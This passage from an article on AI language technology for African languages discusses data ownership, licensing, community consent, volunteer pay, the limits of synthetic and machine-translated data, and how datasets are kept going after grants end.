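But a working model helps people only if someone builds it into a service. In 2025 South Africa's health department endorsed Self-Cav, a WhatsApp chatbot that answered young people's questions about sex, HIV prevention and mental health, but only in English.

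### Who controls the data?

Chair advises anyone looking at the sudden interest in African languages to "follow the money". Companies that once ignored these languages now see new markets in them, and people who give their voices to a dataset may have no part in the products built from it. Better speech recognition could also help governments listen in on conversations they could not previously process.

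African organisations have a large role in the projects. The Hub that leads LINGUA Africa is based in Kenya, and 21 of the 26 chosen organisations have an African address, though one of the 21 is the World Health Organization. Funders can still decide which kinds of work to support and when to stop.

Open licences make the problem harder. Lombard credits earlier open research for much of MzansiLM's progress, but a licence that lets a student in Kampala use a dataset without asking permission gives Google and Microsoft the same right. The leaders of African Next Voices mention two alternative licences, NOODL and Esethu, which are meant to let Africans use data freely while asking wealthier commercial users to give something back. These terms are fairer in principle but hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company has trained its model on.

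Some communities do not want their language in a dataset. Chair has seen younger people eager to record a language to connect with family, while their elders refused because they considered the language private. She thinks projects should document the refusal and stop. That works when a community's members agree, but nobody has a clear right to decide for all the speakers of a language. Chair suggests involving official language councils as well as local leaders, but admits she has no full answer.

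Unpaid work raises a related question of fairness. Volunteers built much of Masakhane's early data, and commercial AI developers can use the pages that volunteers add to Common Crawl. Many volunteers consider the work worthwhile because they want better tools for their language. That is a good reason to volunteer for people who can spare the time, but it would be a poor excuse for a well-funded project not to pay. African Next Voices promises "fair compensation", though its leaders don't give the rate.

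### Can machines supply the missing data?

Artificial data would be much cheaper than having people record or write everything, but so far it has been least useful for the languages whose speakers most need it. CLEAR Global added computer-generated speech to real recordings in Dholuo and Chichewa, but speech recognition improved by only about 6 per cent and remained too poor for practical use. When researchers asked language models for text in Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, some produced Hausa instead.

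Machine-translated text has worked better for teaching models facts. *Lugha-Llama* found that English educational text improved a model's performance in African languages. To find out why, it translated 200 million tokens of that text into Swahili, and concluded that the content mattered more than the language. Translation can therefore give a model material on science or history that few people have yet written in Swahili.

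Machine-translated text is less useful for teaching a model to write naturally than for adding to its knowledge, so a model trained on it will probably write stiffly. In CLEAR Global's tests, reviewers compared machine translations with human ones, and a score of 50 per cent would have meant that they had no preference. The machine translations scored 35 per cent for keeping the meaning in humanitarian texts, but less than 15 per cent for sounding natural.

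Many of the best dictionaries and grammars of African languages still exist only in print, and scans are often so inconsistent that people have to retype the text. Ife Adebara, one of the leaders of African Next Voices, compares leaving this material unused to oil producers burning off gas they have no use for.

### What happens when a grant ends?

Datasets can last much longer than the projects that made them. The 2023 Setswana model used text that South African researchers released in 2014. The Hub is now working with the Lacuna Fund, an earlier funder, to locate the datasets that the fund supported and keep them available.

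Leaderboards and software need more continuous maintenance. New models come out every few months, test questions leak into training data, and someone has to correct the mistakes that speakers report. A one-off grant can pay for 500 hours of speech, but it won't keep a Kikuyu speech recogniser running after its developers have moved to other jobs. CLEAR Global recommends including maintenance in the original budget and training people in the region to do it.
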